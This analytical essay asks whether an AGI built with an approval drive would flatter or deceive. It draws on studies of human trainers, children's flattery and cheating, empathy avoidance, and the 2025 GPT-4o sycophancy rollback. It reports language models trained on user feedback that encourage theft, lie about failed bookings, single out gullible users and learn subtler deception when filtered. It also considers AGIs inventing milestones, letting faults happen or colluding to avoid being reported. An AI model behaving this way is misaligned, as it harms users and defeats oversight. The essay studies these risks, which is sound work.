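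In earlier experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. After each move, the trainer responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The dogs' moves covered every possible step on a small grid, so the experimenters could add up what each trainer would have given a dog that walked along the path, turned off through the garden and returned to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20.

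When asked afterward, 92% of the trainers said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all, so they hadn't simply overlooked what dogs like. Seventeen trainers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so it could earn praise by pacing up and down. Only one trainer gave feedback suited to a dog that wanted as much reward as possible.

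The second experiment tested whether people would notice the problem if they trained one dog for longer, so 37 people each trained a dog for eight simulated days. The dog improved until it walked straight to the door, but on the last day it walked around the loop. The trainers gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the days went by, and some seemed to be weaning the dog off praise. Even so, 24 of the 37 gave the dog a net reward for walking around the loop.

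The later paper adds experiments in which people used feedback to teach learning programs, some of which maximized reward while others treated feedback as a signal. Ho and colleagues again found that people were strongly inclined to use feedback as communication. Punishment seems to work similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that gets the message across to be as effective as a harmful one.

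These experiments are about what teachers expect, and training a cartoon dog on a grid is very different from bringing up a child. They don't show that learners fail to enjoy praise, since a child can be delighted by a compliment and also learn from it what the parent wants. But they identify a risk in building an approval drive. The drive makes approval rewarding in itself, while the people giving it will mostly think they are passing on information, so they are unlikely to check whether their thanks and compliments add up to a reason to do the wrong thing.

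### Language models trained to please simulated users

Every rating in the corridor is correct, because forward steps are good and backward steps are bad. Problems arise only when an agent adds the ratings up, so an agent that considers one rating at a time is safe. It is no longer safe when people approve of something that is bad for them, because a single reply can then earn praise it doesn't deserve.

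Developers usually pay people to rate a language model's answers, then train the model to give answers that rate highly. Feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, is free and more closely tied to what keeps customers happy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a model might learn from this kind of feedback. Language models played the users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

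Most of the experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot replied, and a simulated user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The researchers repeated the process with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

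There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, steal or gamble, and they gave better ratings when it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking system always returned an error that only the chatbot could see. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users asked about politics in a way that revealed their own opinions.

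The original model behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it was doing harm in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or questioned whether the customer should travel at all. When people asked about a risky activity, it left out the dangers. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

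In these experiments, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. That is reasonable for the booking problem, since no customer could see the error. It is much less realistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than have someone encourage their gambling. So Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of therapy user. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent, and the simulated ratings differed accordingly.

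Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A model that can tell users apart gets the highest total reward by giving each group what that group rewards. If it had to treat everyone alike, the majority's preferences would prevail.

The notes about gullibility seemed to make the task easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the users differed only in their favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit those described as gullible. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the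 model had to work out which users were gameable during the conversation. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

The researchers mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. They then had a second language model read the conversations and remove any harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked reliably. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through.

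The filter changed how the model deceived customers about bookings. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the error message, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the customer as deceptive, but it often missed this subtler behavior. A caregiver who punishes only the lies they catch could similarly teach an AGI with an approval drive to deceive in ways that are harder to detect.

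Williams and colleagues let one of the trained therapy models write out its reasoning where the user could not see it. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it sometimes misread the situation to make the justification fit. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, and warn that what a model writes before answering may not reflect how it arrives at the answer.

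The evidence that a model can learn this behavior is fairly strong. Models from another family, the largest more than three times the size, also became harmful. But the experiments don't measure how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers set the conditions under which simulated users reward bad advice, and they admit that some were unrealistic. In the conversations about risky choices, for instance, users who took the risk had a good experience and gave better ratings afterward. Still, given the 2% result, the behavior could arise even if only a few real users were like the simulated ones, as long as the model could recognize them.

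The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so nothing in the study depended on a long plan. In exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges, training was unstable and didn't produce much more harm. The shortsightedness that kept TAMER out of positive circuits didn't protect the pharmacist, because encouraging her was rewarded immediately.

### GPT-4o and the measurement of sycophancy

A milder case involved real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began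 restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably added to the problem because it can favor agreeable answers.

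This is the developer's own explanation of its mistake, and it falls well short of an experiment. Several things changed at once, and the account includes no measurement of the model's sycophancy before or after. It is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company went ahead because of the positive response from users.

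So the final check relied on the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to win approval will look better in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' judgment block a release even when the metrics look good.

Standard tests of sycophancy can miss manipulative behavior. Williams and colleagues gave their models two of them. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is…". The second measures whether a model's comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and there was no difference when only 2% of users in training had been gameable.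 Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but left the therapy model about as harmful as before.

Both tests look for a general habit of agreeing. A model that encourages theft only when a user seems dependent on it probably won't change its answer to a quiz question. To catch it, someone would have to test it with the kinds of users it learned to exploit, and only the developer is likely to have those conversations.

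*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account of the update, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But people would still count as satisfied if they never regretted the flattery, or if the model had gradually made them easier to please. Hibbard gave up his own proposal because an AI could change people in this second way, and Byrnes predicts for the same reason that an AGI working for people's eventual approval would brainwash them.

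### From a training signal to a lifelong drive

Human approval shaped the language models during training, when ratings determined how the developers' software adjusted them. After that, a model received no reward when a user was pleased. GPT-4o flattered people because training had made flattering replies more likely, so we need not assume that it wanted their approval. An AGI with an approval drive would receive reward throughout its life and would keep learning what brings more of it.

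TAMER is closer to such a drive in one respect, because it learns to predict the trainer's ratings and can use those predictions as reward when the trainer is absent. The five cars that Knox and Stone watched went in circles for predicted praise after people had stopped giving any. Byrnes's predictor would likewise let an AGI find it rewarding to imagine someone's approval. But TAMER only learns which actions earn praise in which situations, so it can't predict that a person would be bored by watching the same car go around for the hundredth time.

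An approval drive is supposed to respond to what the other person feels, so crudely repeating the same steps for praise would stop being rewarding once the AGI realized that this annoyed people. The repetition would have to look like useful work to last. If an owner thanks an assistant at every milestone, the assistant has a reason to divide a project into more milestones, and if the owner is especially grateful when it fixes something, it has a reason to let small things break. People do this at work too, and a manager who sees only the repairs may never learn that an employee let the problems happen.

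The drive might also prevent some of the deception that Williams and colleagues observed. Their booking model lost nothing by lying, because the simulated customer never found out. If upstream generalization gave an AGI the discomfort that people feel even about secret wrongdoing, lying about a booking would be punishing from the start. Nobody knows how strong that discomfort would be, or whether the AGI would learn to avoid the thoughts that trigger it.

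Imagining the pharmacist's reaction would not help her. It would only make the AGI more inclined to agree, because the chatbot hides nothing from her when it praises her plan, and she is pleased to hear it. The AGI would need another feeling that outweighs her approval, such as sympathy for what will happen to her when she loses her job, or concern for what a more sensible person would think of the advice.

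An AGI would probably also be able to treat people differently, and a lifelong drive for approval could make this worse. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. An AGI that spent years with the same few caregivers would know which of them liked compliments, which never checked its work, and which were lonely.

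Flattery would also be harder to correct in an AGI that learns continually. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within about a day because it had kept the previous version, which differed only by a known set of changes. An AGI might become a flatterer over several months, while also learning its job and getting to know the people around it. Restoring a copy from before the flattery began would erase that learning too, and its caregivers would have to decide that the restoration was worthwhile even though they had been enjoying the compliments.

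## Children who seek their caregivers' approval

Children already have the kind of drive that Byrnes would give an AGI. They learn continually for years, a few caregivers praise and scold them, and most care a great deal what those caregivers think. Most grow up reasonably decent, which is the best evidence that an approval drive can work at all. But preschoolers flatter people to their faces, and some will cheat to live up to a compliment.

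### How approval passes on norms

A parent's scolding immediately teaches a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom, without the danger of trying it. When a crop fails, a farmer may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique, but an experienced neighbor can frown at the technique while he is still using it. Because learning from approval is safer and faster than trial and error, finding approval rewarding was an evolutionary advantage. It also motivated people to maintain a good reputation. Foragers who often move camp can own only what they can carry, so they depend on companions who are willing to hunt and share with them.

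If approval is rewarding and disapproval is punishing, norms can spread without anyone stating them. Adults look pleased when a child divides food fairly and angry when she grabs too much. The child learns to share, and as an adult she reacts the same way to children. Grunts and cries would be enough to show approval and disapproval, so norms could have started spreading this way before language.

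However, the teacher and the learner must want roughly the same thing, or the learner would do better to ignore the teacher. In the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early human cooperation, their interests could have overlapped from the start. After a collective hunt, everybody is there when the hunters divide the meat and can see who takes more than a fair share. Neither a child nor its parents want the group to turn on the child. This explains how norms could have spread, but it is hard to check against events almost two million years ago.

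Even when interests overlap, approval passes on whatever people approve of. This may help explain why divination persists, since a community can reward its members for consulting an oracle whether or not the oracle is ever right. An AGI that learned norms through an approval drive would pick up its caregivers' actual preferences, including any preference for good news.

### When children begin to flatter

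Children seem to discover that preference at about the age of four. University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head* describes a study in which the psychologists Genyue Fu and Kang Lee asked preschoolers aged 3 to 6 to rate drawings by strangers and by people they knew, sometimes with the artist in the room. The three-year-olds gave the same ratings regardless of who the artist was or whether the artist was present. About half of the four-year-olds gave more generous ratings when the artist was present. The five- and six-year-olds flattered both strangers and people they knew, but gave more praise to the people they knew.

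Lee thinks that adults flatter either to show gratitude or to invest in someone who may be useful later. He said he couldn't tell which the children were doing, but he leaned toward investment because the older ones also flattered strangers. A reader of the magazine suggested that the children might simply not want to hurt the artist's feelings. A follow-up experiment counts somewhat against pure kindness, because six-year-olds raised their ratings more for people they were likely to meet again, even though a stranger they would never see again could also be hurt.

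None of this shows that the children found approval rewarding in itself. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) comes closer to testing this, with a similar experiment on 36 boys aged 12 to 15, half of them autistic. Each boy rated ten drawings on a seven-point scale. A second experimenter then asked him to re-rate two drawings he had placed in the middle of the scale, one of which she claimed to have drawn. The boys without autism raised their rating of that drawing by an average of one point, and the autistic boys by 0.11 points. Neither group changed its rating of the other drawing much.

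The boys also answered a questionnaire about what makes them happy, with items such as overhearing a teacher tell the principal what a terrific student you are. Those who got less pleasure from social situations flattered less (the correlation between lack of social pleasure and flattery was −0.53). Lack of physical pleasure was almost unrelated to flattery (−0.09). This is consistent with a liking for approval driving flattery, and it suggests that a designer who strengthened the liking might also get more flattery. But the sample was small, and a correlation can't establish the cause. Chevallier and colleagues point out that the autistic boys might instead have failed to foresee that a low rating would hurt.

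Children also want credit for good deeds. Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello (2023) had four-year-olds clear some things away, either to help a toy dog or just to get them out of the way. The children who had helped the dog were quicker to tell their partner about it and more likely to protest when someone else got the credit. The effect was stronger when the job was hard. There is nothing wrong with a child reporting a real good deed, but the drive becomes a problem when the useful work is hard to see and a showier job is available.

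A five-year-old who overrates a drawing may not have done anything wrong. Parents tell children to be honest but also expect them to be polite, and by 7 to 9, according to research that Chevallier and colleagues review, children can say outright that politeness sometimes comes first. The flattering child may have learned what the adults were teaching. Flattery becomes a problem when someone needs an accurate answer, as when an engineer asks an AGI whether a bridge design is safe. A drive that responds to pleased faces would work the same way there as when a stranger asks a child about a drawing. The AGI would have to learn the difference from people who were displeased by false reassurance, and they would first have to find out that it was false.

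### Praise that leads to cheating

Children can also deceive people to keep approval they already have. Li Zhao, Gail Heyman, Lulu Chen and Kang Lee demonstrated this in 2017 with 300 children in eastern China, half aged three and half aged five. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Praising Kids’ Smarts May Lead to Cheating*, each child played a practice round, guessing whether the number on a hidden card was higher or lower than 6. The experimenter called every guess correct. She told some children "You are so smart" and others "You did very well this time", and gave the rest no praise.

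The children then played for a prize, which they would win by guessing at least three out of six cards correctly. After five cards, the experimenter told each child that they had two right, so the prize depended on the last card. She put it on the table, got the child to promise not to peek, and left the room. A hidden camera showed that nearly 60% of the children who had heard that they were smart looked at the card, compared with just over 40% of those in the other two groups.

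The researchers argue that "smart" describes who the child is and so gives the child something to live up to, while "you did very well" describes one performance. In UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat*, Zhao says that children called smart feel pressure to meet others' expectations, "even if they need to cheat to do so". The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't measure the pressure. Praise also doesn't account for all the cheating, since two children in five cheated for the prize without being called smart.

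The game added to the temptation to cheat. Guessing a hidden card takes no skill, so the children could honestly keep up their reputation for being smart only by luck. An AGI could be in the same position if its caregivers admired it for something it couldn't do reliably, such as predicting elections. It could admit its limits and lose some of their admiration, or hide its mistakes.

In a second paper, *Telling young children they have a reputation for being smart promotes cheating*, the same four researchers left out the direct compliment. They tested 323 children of the same ages in two studies. As Science News' *Telling children they’re smart could tempt them to cheat* reports, some children heard that they had a reputation for being smart, some heard that they had one for cleanliness, and some heard nothing about their reputation. Those told they had a reputation for being smart were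 the most likely to peek. The approval of people who weren't present was enough to raise cheating, as long as it was for the skill being tested.

More recent experiments with 210 Chinese children aged 5 and 6 suggest that the effect is repeatable, at least in China. According to the University of Wollongong's *Telling a young child they are ‘smart’ seems like a good idea*, the children first succeeded at an easy counting task, and an adult then gave them a reason for their success or no reason. On a later test, 64.3% of the children told they were smart cheated, compared with 38.1% of those told they had been lucky, 35.7% of those told they had worked hard, 35.7% of those given no reason and 21.4% of those told the task was easy. If the five groups were equal in size, 27 of 42 children cheated in the "smart" group and 15 of 42 in the group given no reason.

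Other claims about praise have not held up as well. In an experiment with 150 American children aged about eight, those told they must be good at puzzles persisted as long after a failure as those told they must have worked hard. The experiment didn't test cheating, but it is a reason not to generalize about praise from a few card-game experiments.

Reputation can also make children more honest. The University of Wollongong article mentions research in which children cheated less after hearing that their classmates considered them good kids. The wish to live up to an image leads to honesty or cheating, depending on the image. This suggests raising an AGI with praise for admitting errors rather than for being brilliant. But an AGI that wants to seem honest could still game this by confessing to small errors and concealing large ones.

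Caregivers can weaken the drive's effect by praising too freely. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* describes how young Japanese children responded to stories in which a teacher praises a child who has failed. They were generally happy with the praise and rated the performance higher, but they were less willing to try a harder task than when the teacher made no comment. Some had begun to notice that the praise was insincere, but it still pleased them. Human politeness toward an AGI could have a similar effect if the AGI found thanks for a bad answer as rewarding as thanks for a good one.

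### Why a child gains by exaggerating

The children described so far misled strangers and experimenters. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) that we should expect children to mislead their own parents too, even in loving families, because natural selection favors somewhat different things in parent and child.

Suppose a mother can keep nursing her child for another month. Let B be the benefit to the child and C the cost to a future brother or sister, both measured in expected descendants. The mother shares half her genes with each of her children, so she has no genetic reason to favor one over another, and selection favors nursing as long as

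B > C.

The child carries all of its own genes but shares, on average, only half of them with a full sibling. From its side, the sibling's loss counts for half, and selection favors demanding milk as long as

B > C / 2.

If the month benefits the child by 3 and sets the sibling back by 4, the mother does better to stop. The child still does better if she continues, because 3 is more than half of 4. They disagree whenever the sibling's loss is between one and two times the child's gain. With a half-sibling, who shares only a quarter of the child's genes, the upper limit rises to four times the gain.

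A small child can't force its mother to feed it, but it knows better than she does how hungry it is, so she has to pay attention when it cries. Once parents respond to crying, a child can gain by crying when it is only slightly hungry, or by acting younger and more helpless than it is. Parents' approval shapes the child's behavior, and the child's approval can shape theirs. Trivers observed that a child can withhold its smiles until it gets its way.

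Selection then favors parents who discount the signal. If children generally cry as though they were twice as hungry as they are, and parents respond by halving their estimate, a child who cries honestly will get too little milk. Even a child who doesn't want extra milk therefore has to exaggerate. Parents can't ignore crying, because some children really are starving. Trivers expected children to deceive with increasing subtlety and parents to discriminate with increasing care.

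He applied the same reasoning to moral education. Parents gain if a child is more generous to its siblings than the child's own genes would favor, so they praise generosity and punish selfishness. Selection should lead the child to accept part of this teaching and resist the rest. For most norms, the truth probably lies somewhere between this picture of conflict and one in which parent and child both want the child to learn fair sharing.

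The theory is about which genes spread, so it doesn't require a baby to scheme. It leaves open whether parents or children win. The biologist Richard Alexander objected that a child who takes more than its parents want to give will later have children who do the same to it, so parents should win in the long run. Richard Dawkins answered that the argument works equally well in reverse, because a gene that makes parents stingy also left its bearers with less when they were young.

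An AGI would share no genes with its caregivers, so Trivers's inequalities don't carry over, but the number that multiplies C still matters. Evolution set it at one half for full siblings, so even a selfish child has some stake in not ruining its family. In an AGI, that number depends on the reward function. Under an approval drive alone, the harm a lie does to other people matters only insofar as the AGI expects or imagines that someone will disapprove. A sympathy drive would add a weight for the harm itself. If designers gave an AI a parent's drives instead of a child's, people could exaggerate their needs to it.

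### What keeps children's manipulation in check

Parents were once children themselves and remember some of the tricks. A father who used to hold the thermometer against a lamp to get out of school will be suspicious of a sudden fever on the day of a test. If Trivers is right, parents have also inherited a tendency to discount their children's signals. But there is little direct evidence that this protects them, and research on adults suggests that flattery tends to work even when it is insincere, although everyone has both given and received it. The cheating experiments used hidden cameras rather than relying on anyone's ability to read a guilty face.

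Caregivers would recognize an AGI's flattery and excuses if it had learned them from people. But no caregiver has ever been an AGI, so they would have no memories to warn them about tricks that only a machine could use. An AGI might, for example, predict how a person would react to a hundred different phrasings of a report and choose the most reassuring one. Some testers of a GPT-4o update sensed that something was off, as a parent might, but OpenAI released it anyway.

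Other people provide better protection. People tend to take a compliment as confirmation of their own worth, while onlookers are more likely to notice what the flatterer wants. So when a child flatters his father, the grandmother may see why at once even if the father doesn't. Children also watch one another. Wolf, Nafe and Tomasello (2021) note that children start managing their reputations at around 5, and that five-year-olds are less likely to steal stickers when another child of the same age is watching. The four-year-olds who protested when someone else got their credit were also policing each other, since a child who falsely claims a good deed usually takes credit from someone who knows the truth.

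This could work for an AGI if several people saw the same behavior and talked about it, but not if each person dealt with the AGI in private. The users who got sensible advice from Williams and colleagues' chatbot could not have known that it was exploiting others. Other AIs might act as the watching peers. But copies of one AGI would have the same drive and might want the same approval, so they could be slow to report each other. They could also share successful tricks much faster than their caregivers could tell each other what they had seen.

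Some signals are hard to fake. Few people can blush at will, and a parent can check a child's claim to have tidied her room by looking at the floor. Facial expressions are less reliable. Chevallier and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers hid their disappointment at an unwanted gift while the giver was present. Less is known about whether young children can convincingly show more feeling than they have, as exaggerating a need would require. Kao, Almeida and Tarullo (2025) observe in *Show Me How You Feel on Your Face* that researchers have neglected children's use of such enhancement.

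An AGI would not give away a lie by blushing, as a child might, because it would control its words, its tone of voice and any face on a screen. Checking its finished work against the world would help as much as it does with children, as long as the checkers understood the work. Unlike parents, programmers could also record the AGI's reward signals and inspect the activity inside it. This would be a large advantage if they could read that activity well enough to see that praise was rewarding it for a lie. But punishing the lies they found could teach it to tell subtler ones, as filtering did with the booking chatbot.

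Children also spend years being bad at deception. The three-year-olds in Fu and Lee's experiment didn't flatter at all, and half of the four-year-olds still didn't. Young children cheat often but crudely. In some experiments that tempted them, for example with a toy hidden in a box, more than 90% of children between 3 and 5 cheated. Adults have many chances to catch a child before she becomes good at deception, and each time her caregivers' disappointment makes cheating a little less attractive. If that works, she is already uncomfortable with cheating by the time she could get away with more of it, and later an imagined audience can cause that discomfort as well as a real one. It is hard to say how much of adult honesty comes from being caught early, because researchers can't ethically raise a comparison group of children who are never caught.

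An AGI might have no such period. If it learned about the world from human writing before its approval drive began to matter, it would know how flattery works before anyone had praised it. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose raising a developing AGI by "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which people gradually give up control over it. They expect that permanent control would fail and might provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. But caregivers would have to judge when the AGI was ready for more freedom, and one with an approval drive that had learned to please them would seem ready too early. Parents make that mistake too, but a teenager who has fooled them enters a world of people about as capable as he is, whereas an AGI might be more capable than the people around it.

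## People who avoid the sight of suffering

Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can feel better by relieving it or by no longer noticing it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes warns against taking the name Sympathy Reward too literally, because the drive motivates people to ignore suffering as well as to reduce it. Psychologists have studied this choice for decades, often by showing volunteers a stranger in trouble and giving the volunteers an easy way to leave.

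### Five ways to switch sympathy off

Suppose Karen's neighbor Paul falls seriously ill. She likes him, so thinking about his pain hurts. But she can avoid thinking about him by walking her dog along a different street and changing the subject when someone mentions him. Byrnes lists five ways to avoid this punishment and considers not paying attention the simplest.

Karen can also think about Paul without seeing him as a person. Byrnes believes that the brain has an innate signal for thinking about someone, and that sympathy depends on it. The signal may stay off if she concentrates on Paul's sores instead of his face, or if he seems to her like an automaton. University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes an experiment in which 173 people read about a homeless man who needed help. Some read that he was homeless because of a drug addiction, others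 because of an illness he couldn't control. The researchers then announced a video of his appeal, with a warning based on earlier viewers' reactions. People who expected helping the addicted man to be emotionally exhausting were more likely to deny that he had a full mental life.

The remaining ways change what Paul's suffering means to Karen. If she dwells on his loud parties, she may start to see him as an enemy, and his pain will no longer hurt her. If he comes to seem unimportant, her sympathy weakens without disappearing. She can also persuade herself that he is doing fine, for example by telling herself that he has his family around him. This makes her feel better even if his family never visits, because the drive responds to how he seems to her.

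All of this can happen innocently, since nobody can pay attention to everyone. It becomes gaming when the unpleasantness itself is the cause, even if Karen doesn't plan it. In Byrnes's model, if relief follows the thought of Paul's family, credit assignment makes that thought more attractive, so it comes to mind sooner the next evening. An AGI that handled customer complaints could learn in the same way to leave the saddest messages unopened or file them as exaggerated.

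### Staying or leaving

People's response to suffering seems to depend on how it makes them feel. *Distress and empathy* (1987), a review of early research, distinguishes feeling alarmed, upset or worried from feeling sympathetic, moved or tender. Empathic distress is an unpleasant feeling of one's own at another person's suffering, and either helping or escaping can end it. Empathic concern is a feeling directed at the other person's welfare, which escape does not satisfy. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson argues that people who feel such concern can want to help someone for that person's own sake.

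But people who help usually benefit too, so it is hard to tell what their goal was. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain how to find out with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, suddenly starts paying attention to Frank, who has money. Frank hopes that she likes him. Then her father sends her two concert tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her choice shows that she wanted to go to the concert, since she lost interest in Frank once she could go without him. To test helpers in the same way, an experimenter has to offer them a way to relieve their own distress without helping the victim.

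Batson and four colleagues did this in 1981. Each of 44 women watched a young woman called Elaine on a television screen. Elaine seemed to be receiving electric shocks and reacting badly to them, though she was really acting. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take the remaining shocks herself. Half of the observers had learned that they would see only the first two of ten rounds, so they could refuse and be done with it. The others would have to keep watching if they refused. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each observer a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either much like her own or very different. These are the shares who agreed to trade places:

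| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed different (low empathy)** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine seemed similar (high empathy)** | 91% | 82% |

There were only 11 women in each condition, so 18% means two women, 91% means ten, and the gap between 91% and 82% is one woman. Most observers who had little in common with Elaine helped if refusing meant having to watch her, and left if they could. Most of those who felt similar to her helped in either case.

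A single experiment of this size would prove little, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments with the same basic design. An easy escape reduced helping only among people who felt mostly distress.

Sympathy Reward sounds more like distress than concern, because it punishes Karen when Paul suffers. But she can still come to want his recovery for its own sake, just as an assistant rewarded for helping Maria might come to want to help her. Batson and Shaw similarly note that reaching any goal may bring pleasure, even if the person wasn't seeking pleasure. However, relief can also teach Karen to avoid seeing Paul by walking the dog down another street. The same drive can train both desires, and their relative strength will depend on what she tries and how well it works.

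### Other selfish explanations

Critics of Batson's theory proposed other benefits that the helpers might have wanted, such as peace of mind. A woman who could leave the room might still expect to picture Elaine that night, and taking the shocks would spare her the memory. Two later experiments therefore varied how easily people expected to forget a victim. Those with more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget easily.

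People may also help because they don't want to be thought callous. Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) gave people false readings of how strongly their bodies were reacting to someone's need. High readings increased helping only among people with an empathic disposition who thought the experimenter knew the reading. Batson and Shaw answer with two studies in which female students could help a lonely young woman. Even among students who believed that nobody would ever know if they refused, those with greater empathy tended to help more.

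People can also punish themselves with guilt, which is harder to remove from an experiment, so Batson's group tried giving volunteers excuses not to help. In one study, volunteers saw a form showing that either five or two of seven other students had promised to help. People with little empathy were less likely to help when only two had promised, but people with a lot of empathy were not. In another study, volunteers had to pass a test before they could take shocks in someone else's place. When the test was so hard that most people would fail, anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could offer to help and then not try. People with little empathy did worse on the hard test than on the easy one, while people with a lot of empathy did better.

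The helpers might instead have wanted credit. To check this, the researchers told some people they could save someone from shocks, then took away the opportunity. People who felt empathy were in a better mood when the victim escaped the shocks by chance than when the shocks were still to come. Someone who wanted only credit would have gained nothing from an escape they didn't cause. This supports Byrnes's decision to treat sympathy and approval as separate streams of reward.

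The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson's group replied with an experiment in which people expected a film to improve their mood anyway, and those who felt empathy still helped. Others proposed that people help in order to share the victim's joy. If so, they should be less willing to help when they won't learn how things turned out. In later tests by Batson's group, people who felt empathy helped even when they didn't expect to learn the outcome.

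Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) were impressed by how well Batson's hypothesis had survived such challenges, but offered a new one. People feel most empathy for those they are close to, and closeness may blur the line between self and other, so helping a close friend may partly be helping oneself. Experiments with shocks and questionnaires are unlikely to settle whether this is true. But for an AGI's designers, whether the agent's motive is selfless matters less than whether it helps when it could easily leave. Across the experiments, people who felt concern often helped even when they could easily leave, though the participants were students and the victim was in front of them.

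### Avoiding empathy before it starts

The volunteers in the escape experiments had already seen Elaine when they made their choice. In ordinary life, people can often avoid seeing the person who is suffering at all.

Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994), in *Empathy Avoidance*, let volunteers choose between two versions of a homeless man's appeal for help, only one of which was likely to arouse empathy. Volunteers who knew they would soon be asked to help him in a demanding way chose the moving version less often than those who expected helping to be easy or didn't know they would be asked. They seem to have avoided empathy because they predicted it would make them want to help. This fits Batson's view that empathy motivates helping, but it also means that a person can avoid feeling real concern by avoiding what would arouse it.

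Shoppers did something similar in an experiment with Salvation Army collectors at a store with two entrances. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Avoiding the Ask*, the collectors sometimes only rang bells, and at other times also looked people in the eye and asked them to give. Asking increased the rate of giving by nearly 60%, but more than a quarter of customers used the other entrance to avoid it. *Fair Weather Avoidance* reports that when the experiment was repeated at a large superstore, only 4.5% avoided being asked, and none did in very cold weather. The effect therefore varies a great deal, and a short walk in the cold was enough to stop it, whereas an AGI could turn its attention elsewhere with almost no effort.

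Some shoppers may have been avoiding an awkward refusal, or may have wanted to keep their money. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) removed both reasons by not asking participants for help. In the basic task, people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards, both of which led to a photograph of a person, such as a child refugee. One deck required them to feel what the person was feeling and write a sentence about it, while the other required them only to describe the person's age and gender. A timer made both tasks take at least ten seconds.

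Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose empathy about 36% of the time, and less often as the task went on. Individuals varied widely, so this doesn't mean everyone preferred detachment. On average, people found an imaginary offer of $1.61 for staying detached as attractive as one of $2 for empathizing, as if empathy cost them 39 cents.

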